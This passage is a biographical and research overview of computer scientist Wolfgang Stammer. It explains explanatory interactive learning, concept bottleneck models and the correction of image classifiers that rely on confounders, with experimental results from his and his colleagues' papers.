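# Wolfgang Stammer: career and research on interactive explainable learning

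## Education, doctorate and present post

Wolfgang Stammer is a German computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken. He works on machine learning models that explain their decisions in terms people understand, and on ways for people to correct the models through those explanations. Many of his experiments concern image classification, in which a model has to name what a picture shows.

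The work combines two fields that developed separately. Explainable AI develops methods for showing people why a model gave its answer, and interactive machine learning develops methods for steering a model with human feedback while it learns. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) write that when researchers keep the two separate, people who only receive explanations remain passive observers, and those who only give feedback often don't know what the model has learned so far.

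### Career

According to his TU Darmstadt page, Stammer studied for a bachelor's degree in cognitive science at the University of Osnabrück (2011 to 2015), a master's in computer science at Goethe University Frankfurt (2016 to 2018), and a doctorate at TU Darmstadt (2019 to 2025). Kristian Kersting, who leads the university's Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning lab, supervised the doctorate. Stammer is still interested in cognitive science. He chaired a doctoral symposium on the subject in 2022, and on his homepage he asks how cognitive systems, biological or artificial, can learn abstract concepts without strong supervision.

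He defended his dissertation on 19 February 2025 and passed with distinction, as he reported on Bluesky (wolfstammer.bsky.social). He then stayed in the same lab as a postdoc. According to Neuroexplicit Models' *Welcome, Wolfgang Stammer!* (2025), he worked with the German AI company Aleph Alpha on the robustness and reliability of vision-language models, which process images and text together, as part of a project named Lab1141.

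Stammer is a postdoctoral researcher in the Computer Vision and Machine Learning Group at Max Planck, under Bernt Schiele. He is also an associated member of Neuroexplicit Models, a research training group at Saarland University. The training group announced his membership on 20 November 2025 and listed him at Max Planck, so he had moved there by then. His TU Darmstadt page still lists him as a postdoc there, but his Max Planck page supersedes that entry.

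One research theme of the Darmstadt lab is combining neural networks with logic. TU Darmstadt describes work on translating logic programs into neural computations, so that a single system can prove properties and learn from examples. It also describes work on explanations that show which facts, concepts or proofs influenced a conclusion. Stammer's research is closest to the work on explanations.

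During his doctorate, Stammer also belonged to hessian.AI, the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence in Darmstadt. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) lists that affiliation only for Kersting. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) lists it for Stammer as well, as do further papers up to 2024.

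### The ideas behind the work

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. It was actually watching its questioner, whose posture changed slightly when the taps reached the right number. Machine learning researchers speak of Clever Hans behaviour when a model gets the right answer by using a confounder, a feature that accompanies the correct label in the training data but not in general.

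In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) altered a well-known collection of bird photographs by putting a small coloured patch in a corner of every training image, using one colour per species. A network can then learn to name the species from the patch and ignore the bird. Such a network will fail on the test images, which have no patches.

The fault does not show up in accuracy figures if the test images contain the same confounder. Friedrich and colleagues measured its effect by training a network on small pictures of clothing with added squares that indicated the correct class. The network classified 99.5% of the training pictures correctly but only 58.3% of the test pictures, where the squares did not indicate the class. A network trained on pictures without squares classified 89.1% of its test pictures correctly.

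Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) is a way of repairing such a model. Teso and Kersting proposed it in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), before Stammer's first paper on the subject. It builds on active learning, in which a model selects examples and a person supplies the correct answers. In XIL the model presents its own answer with an explanation, often a map of the image regions that mattered for the prediction. The person corrects the answer, the explanation or both, and the model trains again with the correction. This repeats until the model is good enough or the budget for human feedback runs out.

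The added step matters most when the model's answer is correct, because a person who sees only the answer has no reason to object. If they also see that the model used the coloured patch, they can tell it to disregard the patch. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) treat such cases, where the model is right for the wrong reasons, as the main target of XIL. They tried the method on models that detect disease in sugar beet leaves.

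People can give a model feedback by marking regions of an image, but much of Stammer's later work involves models that a person can correct in words, which have to be built differently. In 2021, Stammer and colleagues built a neuro-symbolic model, a type that combines neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with explicit symbols or rules. One module turns a picture into a table listing the shape, size, material and colour of each object, and the other classifies the picture from that table. A person can therefore give the model feedback using terms such as "colour" or "size", which do not exist at the level of pixels.

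A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has a similar structure. One network, *g*, predicts a set of concepts *c* from an image *x*. A second network, *f*, predicts the final answer *y* from those concepts alone, so the whole model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). For the bird photographs, the concepts are properties such as beak colour, and Steinmann and colleagues used 112 of them to tell 200 classes of bird apart. If *g* predicts a black beak where the beak is brown, a person can overwrite that value, which is called an intervention, and *f* then recomputes the answer.

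The design limits interventions to repairing mistakes made by *g*. If every concept is correct and the final answer is still wrong, either the concepts do not contain enough information for the task or *f* has learned a misleading pattern, and there is no concept value left to correct.

### The dissertation and its background

Stammer's dissertation, *The Value of Symbolic Concepts for AI Explanations and Interactions*, has been online in TUprints, the university's publication server, since April 2025. Neuroexplicit Models summarizes his doctoral work as neuro-symbolic approaches to explainable AI.

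In *Neural Concept Binder*, Stammer, Wüst and colleagues (2024) adopt a broad definition of a concept as "the label of a set of things that have something in ...". A concept can apply to a whole scene (a park), an object in the scene (a bird) or a property of the object (the bird's colour). In his doctoral papers, the "explanations" of the dissertation's title are the reasons a model gives using such labels, and the "interactions" are a person's responses in the same vocabulary.

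In the 2020 plant study, the scientists gave feedback on regions of an image. By 2021 the feedback concerned named properties of objects, which the model had learned from labelled scenes. *Interactive Disentanglement* (2022) reduced the amount of labelling by using weak supervision and prototypes, or typical examples, of each concept. By 2024 Stammer and colleagues were extracting concepts from images without any labels. Nothing guarantees that these concepts match human ones, so it is more important that a person can inspect them.

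### Collaborators

Stammer has done much of his research jointly with others. His homepage lists a selection of 24 papers besides his dissertation. Kersting co-authored 22 of them, and Stammer is listed first on four. A colleague is listed first on most of the others, so calling the methods "his" can overstate his role.

Patrick Schramowski was the first author of the 2020 plant study and shared first authorship with Stammer in 2021, so the two share credit for moving from correcting image regions to correcting concepts. Schramowski also worked on *Interactive Disentanglement*.

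Felix Friedrich led the 2022 typology, which breaks XIL methods down into common steps and compares six of them on the same tasks. He then worked with Stammer on *Learning by Self-Explaining* (Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023), a procedure that needs no person at the start. It pairs a model with an internal critic, a second model that assesses how useful the first one's explanations are for the task. In the simplest version, the critic tries to classify an image from its explanation alone, and the first model trains further on the result. A coloured patch is a useful clue as long as it goes with the label, so a critic trained only on confounded images could in principle rate it as useful. The experiments did find that confounders had less influence after this training, but the procedure is meant to come before human feedback, and a person still has reason to check the explanations.

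David Steinmann has worked with Stammer mainly on concept bottlenecks. In the original design, an intervention corrects the model on only one image, so a person may have to make the same correction repeatedly. Steinmann and colleagues added a memory that stores each intervention with an internal encoding of the image that prompted it. When the encoding of a new image is close enough, the model reapplies the stored correction. Steinmann also led *Object-Centric Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), which adapts these models to images with many objects.

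With Antonia Wüst, Stammer has studied how models acquire visual concepts and combine them. Besides *Neural Concept Binder*, the two worked on *Pix2Code* (2024), which composes visual concepts into programs, and *Bongard in Wonderland* (2025), which tested vision-language models on classic visual puzzles. In May 2025 wolfstammer.bsky.social reported that the models struggled even with simple concepts such as the direction of a spiral.

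Stefano Teso, of the University of Trento, proposed the XIL framework with Kersting, took part in the plant study and led the 2022 overview of explanations in interactive learning. Schiele, Stammer's present supervisor, co-wrote *What's in the Bottle?* (2026), a survey of concept bottleneck models, with Steinmann and Kersting.

Teso and Stammer also organised events with Elizabeth Daly of IBM Research and Öznur Alkan, then also at IBM. The four held a workshop on interactive machine learning at AAAI 2022, a major AI conference. It was the conference's first on the subject, according to AIhub's *AAAI2022 workshops round-up 1* (2022). Stammer's Darmstadt page lists him as workshop chair, but the call for papers on the UAI mailing list named Daly as chair and Stammer as one of the organisers. The four also gave a tutorial at the conference. According to the programme on its website, *AAAI22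 XIML Tutorial*, Alkan introduced the motivation and challenges, Teso and Daly covered local and global explanations, and Stammer presented concept-based explanations.

### Stated views on explanation

On his homepage, Stammer says he believes that AI systems must use "verifiable, concept-level statements" to explain their decisions effectively, and that the communication must go both ways, as in a conversation between people.

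A demand for verifiable statements can mean that they must be true of the picture or that they must correctly describe the model's computation. A person can check the statement "this object is gray" by looking at the picture, but even if it is true, it is harder to establish whether the model relied on the grayness. Concept bottleneck models partly address this problem by design, because their final prediction depends only on the concept values.

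Teso and colleagues argue for two-way communication on practical grounds, because people who do not understand a model give poor feedback, which wastes their effort and can make the model worse. Their example is EluciDebug, an earlier system for sorting email. It showed users which words it associated with work messages and which with personal ones, and let them raise or lower each word's weight. This helped them understand the system better and adapt it to their needs more quickly. With labels alone, a user could have marked a colleague's message about baseball as personal, but could not have told the system which words to rely on.

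The same overview shows why this is difficult to do well. An explanation should include everything important to the decision without overwhelming the reader. The system should always act on feedback and let users easily undo their changes. Teso and colleagues concluded in 2022 that no general method met all such requirements.

At Max Planck, Stammer now frames his question more broadly, in terms of compositionality, the building of complex representations from simpler parts. He asks whether the right part for a given task is a concept, an object, a relation, a program or a logical proposition. He expects compositionality to reconcile power with intelligibility, although many researchers assume that making a model intelligible takes away some of its power. He states no position on AI risk or regulation on his homepage or institutional profiles.

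## Correcting a model through its explanations

Stammer's early papers argue that when a model is right for the wrong reason, a person who can see that reason should correct the model. Two simpler options are to repair the training data, by collecting new examples without the confounder or removing it from the old ones, or to judge the model only by its accuracy.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model that predicted risk for pneumonia patients and learned from hospital records that asthma lowered the risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had received better care, so they did well in the records. Testing the model's accuracy on more records of the same kind would not have exposed the error.

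Repairing the data works if someone knows what is wrong with it. Schramowski and colleagues argued in 2020 that checking for every possible confounder, or collecting a new dataset each time one turns up, takes too much time and money, and they offered XIL as an alternative.

### The loop step by step

The loop starts with training the model on a small set of labelled examples. The model then selects an example from a larger unlabelled pool, usually one whose label would be especially informative, and shows a person its prediction and explanation. After the person responds, the program converts any correction into a form usable for training, adds the example to the labelled set and retrains the model.

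In Schramowski and colleagues' version, the person does nothing if the label and the explanation are both right. If the label is wrong, they supply the correct one and give no feedback on the explanation. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, they mark the parts of the input that the model should not have used.

A person can also correct a model's prediction and its explanation at the same time. Teso and colleagues describe a model that labels a husky as a wolf because of the snow in the background, which often appeared with wolves in the training pictures. Correcting the label to "husky" gives the model the right answer but doesn't identify the snow as the cause of the mistake. Marking the snow as irrelevant adds that information.

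The experiments mostly use three explanation methods. Input gradients measure how much the prediction would change if each pixel changed slightly. LIME alters parts of the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from the last convolutional layer of an image network, which still records roughly where things are in the picture.

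All three explain one prediction at a time. Correcting a model this way can be slow, and Teso and colleagues note that people may struggle to understand the model as a whole from many separate explanations. They also discuss systems that summarise a model as a set of rules, where editing one condition can affect many examples. However, people using XIL only need to correct faults that the model shows, so they don't have to annotate every example in advance.

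### Two ways to use a correction

Ross and colleagues put the correction into the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. Their "right for the right reasons" loss has three terms:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The letter *n* indexes the training examples, *k* the classes and *i* the input features, such as pixels. The value of feature *i* in example *n* is xₙᵢ. The label yₙₖ is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to that class. The θⱼ are the model's adjustable parameters. A person supplies the matrix A, in which Aₙᵢ is 1 if they have marked feature *i* as irrelevant in example *n* and 0 otherwise. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and third terms.

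The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the third is a common penalty on large parameters. The correction is in the second term, where the derivative ∂/∂xₙᵢ measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in one feature. Any such response increases the loss where Aₙᵢ is 1 but not where it is 0, so training pushes the model towards answers that do not depend on the features marked 1.

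Developers normally choose λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on a validation set, but Ross and colleagues warn that this can mislead if the validation set contains the same confounder. They recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. If λ₁ is much larger than that, the labels have too little influence on training, and the model does no better than guessing.

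They tested the loss on pictures of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test, compared with 96% when trained and tested on pictures without squares. With the squares marked as irrelevant, the network again scored 96%.

In another experiment, on small artificial images, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, to make a network switch from one rule to another. When they included marked examples in every training batch, 50 were enough. They also proposed a method for cases where nobody can say in advance what is irrelevant. After training one model, the program marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant and trains another model, which then has to use a different rule. An expert can then compare a few models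 instead of correcting many examples.

Adding counterexamples to the training data is the main alternative to changing the loss. The program copies the example, keeps its label and changes the part the person marked, for instance by filling it with random values. A model that relied on that part will make mistakes on the copies. The method works with any model, including those without usable gradients, but the copies take up storage and lengthen training.

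Schramowski and colleagues compared two correction methods, counterexamples and the loss function of Ross and colleagues, on clothing pictures with misleading squares. A simple network scored 48% on the test without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per training image and 85% with three. It also scored 85% with the loss function. A simulated annotator supplied the corrections and never missed or misplaced one.

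Counterexamples repair the training data, so XIL is closer to the rival view than it first appears. XIL adds a way for a person to find out which repair the model needs.

### Diseased sugar beet leaves

The 2020 plant study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, applied XIL to a confounder that nobody had deliberately added to the data. The task was to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease. The team cut discs from the leaves, placed them on agar (a nutrient jelly), and photographed them on five consecutive days. The dataset had 2,410 samples, 1,906 of them from infected plants. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

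One network used ordinary colour images and another used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths. The hyperspectral network reached 99% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives healthy and infected leaves equal weight. The researchers found this suspiciously good for a difficult task. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network identified infected samples largely from the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

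A plant biologist examined the explanations and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The team turned this judgement into a mask for every sample and retrained the network with a modified version of Ross and colleagues' loss. The modified loss penalised gradients at the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses, rather than at the input pixels. The researchers chose λ₁ by looking at the resulting explanations.

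After the correction, the hyperspectral network focused on the leaf, and often on the spots. Its accuracy on the ordinary test fell from 99% to 95%. To test it without the confounder, the team replaced the background of the test images. When they used an average background value, accuracy rose from 81% before the correction to 87% after it. When they used an average taken over whole images, it rose from 50%, which is chance level, to 82%.

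On the ordinary test alone, the uncorrected network looked like the better choice. The other two tests are better evidence for the correction, but they reuse laboratory images with artificial backgrounds and do not show how the network would perform in a field. The correction was less successful for the network that used colour images. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the team could not make it ignore the background completely.

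A real biologist took part, but the interaction was simulated. One rule covered the whole dataset, so nobody had to check the leaves one by one. The correction therefore took little effort, but this approach would not work as well for a confounder that differs from image to image.

The study also included an online survey of trust with 106 participants. They watched a simulated model learn to classify black-and-white images of nine pixels as its accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. One group saw no explanations, another saw explanations that settled on the correct rule, and a third saw explanations that settled on a wrong one. The third group trusted the model significantly less than the other two did, even though the model was just as accurate. Correct explanations did not produce significantly more overall trust than no explanations. Because participants never corrected the model, the survey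 is weaker evidence for letting people change a model's reasons than for showing them those reasons.

### Comparing six methods

By 2022 researchers had developed several versions of XIL and tested them in different ways. Friedrich and colleagues proposed a typology with four common steps: Select (choosing examples), Explain (showing the model's reasons), Obtain (collecting feedback) and Revise (changing the model). The journal version of their paper appeared in 2023.

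The team used three datasets. Two contain images with artificial squares, one of digits and the other of clothing. The third, ISIC19, contains photographs of skin lesions, some with coloured patches next to the lesion. They removed the photographs with patches from the test set. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Explanation used | How feedback changes the model | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
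|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | none | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) | input gradients | penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| Right for Better Reasons (RBR) | influence functions | penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | contextual decomposition | penalty | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| HINT | Grad-CAM | reward for using relevant regions | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
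| Counterexamples | LIME | added training images | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

Every method did well on the digits. HINT did not help on the clothing. It rewards the model for using the right region, and a model can do that while still using the square. No method improved accuracy on the skin lesions, and RBR lowered it.

One possible reason is that the skin photographs contained other confounders. After correcting a model for the coloured patches, the researchers noticed from its explanations that it was using the dark corners of the pictures. This was useful to discover, but it also means that a model corrected for one wrong reason can still rely on another.

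Friedrich and colleagues also found that the methods overfit to the type of explanation used in training. They measured how much of the confounding area an explanation highlighted. On the skin lesions, RRR with Grad-CAM reduced this share from 35.2% to 0.9% when measured with Grad-CAM, but only from 63.6% to 34.7% when measured with LIME.

This is a serious problem for XIL, because a person usually sees only one kind of explanation. If that explanation no longer shows the confounder, they may conclude that the model has stopped using it. Schramowski and colleagues had already noted that the approach assumes explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model computes. The comparison gave good reason to check this assumption with a second explanation method and, where possible, with test data without the confounder.

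The feedback in these experiments came from masks prepared in advance. To imitate human error, the team tried masks that covered only half of the square and others that covered an unrelated area. Most methods worked nearly as well with half the square, but counterexamples improved digit accuracy by only 6.7 percentage points, compared with 20 for complete masks. Unrelated masks should have made little difference, but with CDEP they improved digit accuracy by 17.8 points, almost as much as correct masks (18.2), so CDEP's success may have had little to do with the feedback. With RBR, unrelated masks reduced digit accuracy by 22.1 points.

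RRR needed only a few dozen marked images to overcome the influence of the squares, though counterexamples needed considerably more. Four of the six methods could also repair a model that had already learned to use the squares, which matters when training from scratch is expensive. These results don't show how often people would notice a confounder or mark it correctly, because the masks already marked the squares.

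### Replacing the person with a critic

In *Learning by Self-Explaining*, the internal critic evaluates the first model's explanations before any person does. For ordinary image networks, these explanations are maps of the important pixels. The first model is trained both to classify the images correctly and to produce maps that the critic can classify. The first goal is meant to keep the model from learning to produce explanations that help the critic but have nothing to do with the model's own decisions.

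Stammer and colleagues tested this on the digits with grey squares. When every training image contained a misleading square, the critic raised test accuracy from 63.5% to 79.0%. They then provided some images without the misleading square. Adding these to ordinary training, with no critic, gave 86.9%, while giving them to the critic instead gave 88.4%. This 1.5-point difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

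This result favours the rival view. If clean images are available, adding them to the training data achieves most of the improvement. The critic is more useful when there are none. It also helped a neuro-symbolic model on computer-generated scenes, raising accuracy from 86.0% to 90.9% with only confounded images and from 91.2% to 95.6% with some clean ones.

The method can also lower accuracy. In another test, the digits themselves were coloured, with a different colour for each digit in training. A map of important pixels looks much the same whether the model uses the digit's colour or its shape, so the critic could not tell the two apart. Even when the critic had clean images, accuracy was 46.0%, compared with 87.2% for ordinary training on the same data. Stammer and colleagues suggested that concept-based explanations would probably solve the problem, but they did not test this. Human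 feedback on image regions had a similar problem in 2021 on the CLEVR-Hans scenes.

### Human control beyond image classification

Two further papers concern how much control people should have over a model after training. *Revision Transformers* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) lets users change a language model's answers to moral questions without retraining it. The system stores users' corrections outside the model, finds the one most similar to a new question and adds it to the prompt. On a dataset of moral judgements, accuracy rose from 63% to 86% with about 30,000 stored corrections, and to 91% after another 3,000 or so. The corrections again came from a dataset, so the experiment shows that the model can follow stored judgements, but not that individual users would find it easy to express their values this way. The paper also warns that malicious users could misuse the system,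 and suggests preventing users from changing some values. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), a position paper without experiments, distinguishes systems by who makes the decision. In a human-in-the-loop system, such as a video recommender that accepts corrections, the AI decides and people guide it. In an AI-in-the-loop system, a person decides and the AI assists, for example by reminding a doctor that a patient has diabetes before the doctor prescribes steroids. Accuracy is a reasonable measure for the recommender, but it is not enough for the doctor's system, because the doctor may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Natarajan and colleagues therefore want researchers to evaluate such systems by their effect on the people involved, including whether patients' health improves.

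## Why explanations should be stated in concepts

A visual explanation highlights the part of an image that mattered for a prediction, but an object's shape, size and colour all occupy the same pixels. If the explanation highlights a gray cube, the model may have used any of the three. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer and colleagues compare this kind of explanation to a child who points at something but can't explain why it matters. They argue that people need explanations in concepts, such as "gray" or "large cube", to find and correct a model's reliance on the wrong property.

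Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues in Berlin reached a similar view independently. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), they write that a map shows where the important features of an image are but leaves the user to work out what they are. Their method produces a separate map for each internal feature of a network, along with parts of other images where that feature was important. They asked participants whether a black border around a picture had influenced a model. With the new explanations, participants recognised the influence in 89.1% of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the others. With Grad-CAM maps, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

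The participants also rated the new explanations as the least clear of the five kinds tested. They knew in advance that the border was the possible problem, and a border is an easier case than colour because it has its own place in the picture.

### The gray cube

Suppose a picture belongs to class 1 if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and the large cube is gray in every training picture of this class. One network might learn the correct rule, while another learns to look for a large gray cube. Both classify the training pictures correctly, and both can produce a map that highlights the cube. The second network fails when the test pictures show cubes in other colors.

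A person who sees only the map cannot tell the two networks apart, and marking regions does not help. Marking the cube as irrelevant discourages the network from using an object it needs, while marking it as relevant approves what the network already does.

Now suppose the model first turns the picture into a table with one row per object, and shows which entries it used. The person sees that "gray" was important and replies, "never use gray". The model can still use "large" and "cube". The correction can apply to one picture, one class or the whole dataset, so the person doesn't have to repeat it for each picture.

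### From picture to correction

The 2021 neuro-symbolic model starts with Slot Attention, a module that divides an image into objects. It has ten "slots", which compete for parts of the image over three rounds until, ideally, each covers one object or stays empty. From each slot, the module predicts an object's shape, size, colour, material and position. For shape, size and colour, the model keeps only the most probable value, so each object gets exactly one colour, for example.

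A Set Transformer then classifies the picture from this table. It is a neural network for unordered collections, which suits the task because swapping the rows for the cube and the cylinder should not change the class.

Next, a method called Integrated Gradients scores how much each table entry contributed to the answer. It starts from a baseline table filled with zeros, moves gradually to the actual table, and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to the entry along the way:

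IGⱼ(z) = (zⱼ − z̃ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂g(z̃ + α(z − z̃))/∂zⱼ dα

Here *z* is the actual table, *z̃* the baseline and *j* the entry. The function *g* is the classifier, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the actual table). The model keeps only the positive scores. In the example, a high score for "gray" in the cube's row reveals the error. The model also gives the person a visual explanation by showing where in the image it found each object with a high-scoring entry.

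The person's feedback enters the training through an additional loss:

L_expl = λ Σᵢ r(Aᵢᵛ, êᵢʰ) + (1 − λ) Σᵢ r(Aᵢˢ, êᵢᵍ)

For training image *i*, êᵢʰ is the visual explanation and êᵢᵍ is the concept explanation, meaning the scores of the table entries. Aᵢᵛ is the person's feedback on image regions, and Aᵢˢ is their feedback on table entries. The function *r* measures how far an explanation conflicts with the feedback, and λ, between 0 and 1, balances the two kinds of feedback. Training minimises this loss together with the usual penalty for wrong answers.

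If the person marks what the model should use, *r* is the squared difference between the feedback and the explanation. If the person rules something out, as in "never use gray", *r* is the "right for the right reasons" penalty, applied to table entries instead of pixels.

The experiments with the neuro-symbolic model used only feedback on concepts, although the formula combines both kinds of feedback. Stammer and colleagues assumed that Slot Attention would find and describe the objects almost perfectly, and focused on errors in the classifier.

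### Results on CLEVR-Hans

To test the approach, the team created CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple three-dimensional objects. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes, each with 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images:

| Class | Rule | Confounder in training and validation images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | large cube and large cylinder | the large cube is always gray |
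| 2 | small sphere and small metal cube | the small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | large blue sphere and small yellow sphere | none |

In the test images, the large cube in class 1 has a random colour, and the small sphere in class 2 can be metal or rubber. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them confounded, and some of its rules involve counting or position. One class requires a small cyan object in front of two red ones.

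The next table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs. The validation images contain the confounders, so a large drop from validation to test suggests that a model relies on them.

| Model | CLEVR-Hans3 validation | CLEVR-Hans3 test | CLEVR-Hans7 validation | CLEVR-Hans7 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary network with visual feedback | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
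| Neuro-symbolic model | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Neuro-symbolic model with concept feedback | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, visual feedback made the ordinary network's maps focus more on the relevant objects but hardly improved its accuracy, which fits the argument about the gray cube. On CLEVR-Hans7, the same kind of feedback raised accuracy by almost five percentage points, so it can help on such scenes. It may do so when a network relies on the wrong objects, rather than on the wrong property of the right object.

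The neuro-symbolic model did better than the ordinary network even without feedback, but the comparison is uneven because its Slot Attention module, unlike the ordinary network, had already learned from labelled objects in the original CLEVR scenes. The rise from 81.7% to 91.3% is better evidence for concept feedback, because both figures come from the same type of model. When the team gave the classifier perfectly accurate tables, it came close to 100% after feedback, so many of the remaining errors probably came from Slot Attention.

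The feedback in this experiment was generous because a program supplied the true class rules for the training images, in effect telling the model what to look for. A real user might only notice that gray should not matter, so the team separately tested a single rule against gray for all classes. With this rule, accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy on all classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Each class has the same number of test images, so average accuracy on the other two classes must have fallen from about 96% to 83%.

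The results also varied widely between runs. The standard deviation for class 1 was 9.6 points before the correction and 8.4 after it. Across all classes, it was 3.1 points before and 6.5 after, both much larger than the overall gain of 1.6. The experiment therefore shows that one sentence of feedback can largely remove a particular error, but not that the model improves overall.

Stammer and colleagues expected good results on real photographs but did not test on any. The reliance on labelled objects is another limit. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) criticises CLEVR-Hans because it typically comes with complete concept labels. Such labels can hide reasoning shortcuts, in which a model reaches correct answers through concepts that don't mean what they should. If the entry "gray" stood for something else, a rule against gray would remove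 the wrong information.

Researchers were still using the dataset in 2025. In *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025), another neuro-symbolic learner did worse on the test images than on the validation images, so a table of concepts does not by itself protect a model from confounders. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) describes a logic-based system, NEUMANN, that avoids them. It uses a Slot Attention module trained on CLEVR, along with background knowledge that people carefully design before training instead of correcting the model afterwards.

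### Reusing corrections

The correction "never use gray" changes how a model uses a concept. A model can also get the concept itself wrong, and people repair this kind of mistake in a concept bottleneck model (CBM) with interventions. Steinmann and colleagues added a memory to these models that reuses such corrections on similar images.

A stored correction is reused for an image only if the distance between the image's encoding and the nearest stored one is within a threshold. A higher threshold means more corrections are reused, but also that more are applied to the wrong images, so the researchers looked for the highest value that did not reduce accuracy on known data.

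They tested this on bird photographs and on two sets of handwritten digits, which the model had to classify as odd or even. One digit set had very few training examples of 9, and the other had misleading colours. The comparison also included fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the images used for the corrections. The figures are test accuracy in percent.

| Test | CBM | CBM with memory | CBM after fine-tuning |
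|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| Digits with few 9s | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| Digits with misleading colours | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 |

The memory improved accuracy in all three tests, but fine-tuning did better in two of them, by a wide margin on the coloured digits. Steinmann and colleagues see the methods as complementary. Adding a correction to the memory requires no further training, and a person can inspect the stored corrections and delete a bad one. Removing a single correction from a fine-tuned network is much harder.

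In the bird test, the memory applied a correction to fewer than 1% of the images that the model already classified correctly, but it missed 87% of the model's mistakes. Where it applied a correction, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. The test was also favourable, because the stored corrections came from the original test photographs and the new images were the same photographs with changes such as blur, noise or different lighting. It shows that the memory can recognise altered versions of familiar photographs, which is easier than recognising a similar mistake on a different bird.

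The program can also use the memory to flag a new image for a person to check if it lies close to several stored mistakes. A common alternative is to flag images on which the model has low confidence. The two methods performed about equally on ordinary bird photographs, but the memory was better at finding mistakes when the training images contained a confounder. This makes sense, because a confounder can make a model confidently wrong. Low confidence was a much better signal on ordinary digits, where the few mistakes had little in common.

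All the corrections in these experiments came from dataset labels. Two later studies, neither involving Stammer, examined how people use concept bottlenecks. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 skin-disease specialists to diagnose photographs and 104 lay people to play blackjack, all with advice from a model. Seven of the specialists changed concept values, as did 23 of the 52 players who had the option. Concept explanations brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Interventions often increased trust in the model, sometimes when that trust was unwarranted.

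Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) obtained a more favourable result under some conditions in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They analysed data from 705 participants, who either sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent or told two species of sparrow apart. In the email task, participants were right 76% of the time without help, 81% with the model's answer alone and 83% with its concepts as well, but the last two figures did not differ significantly. When the model's answer was wrong, however, participants who also saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. Letting participants change the concepts brought no further improvement overall in the email task.

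Across both tasks, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks help when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use the interventions. This supports a narrower claim than Stammer's general argument for concepts. Both studies measured the decisions people made with a model's help, so they don't show whether people's corrections would improve the model.

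### A hidden mistake in Pong

An image classifier can often rely on the properties of single objects, but a program that plays a game also has to consider how objects relate to each other. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, including Stammer, extended the approach to such programs in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

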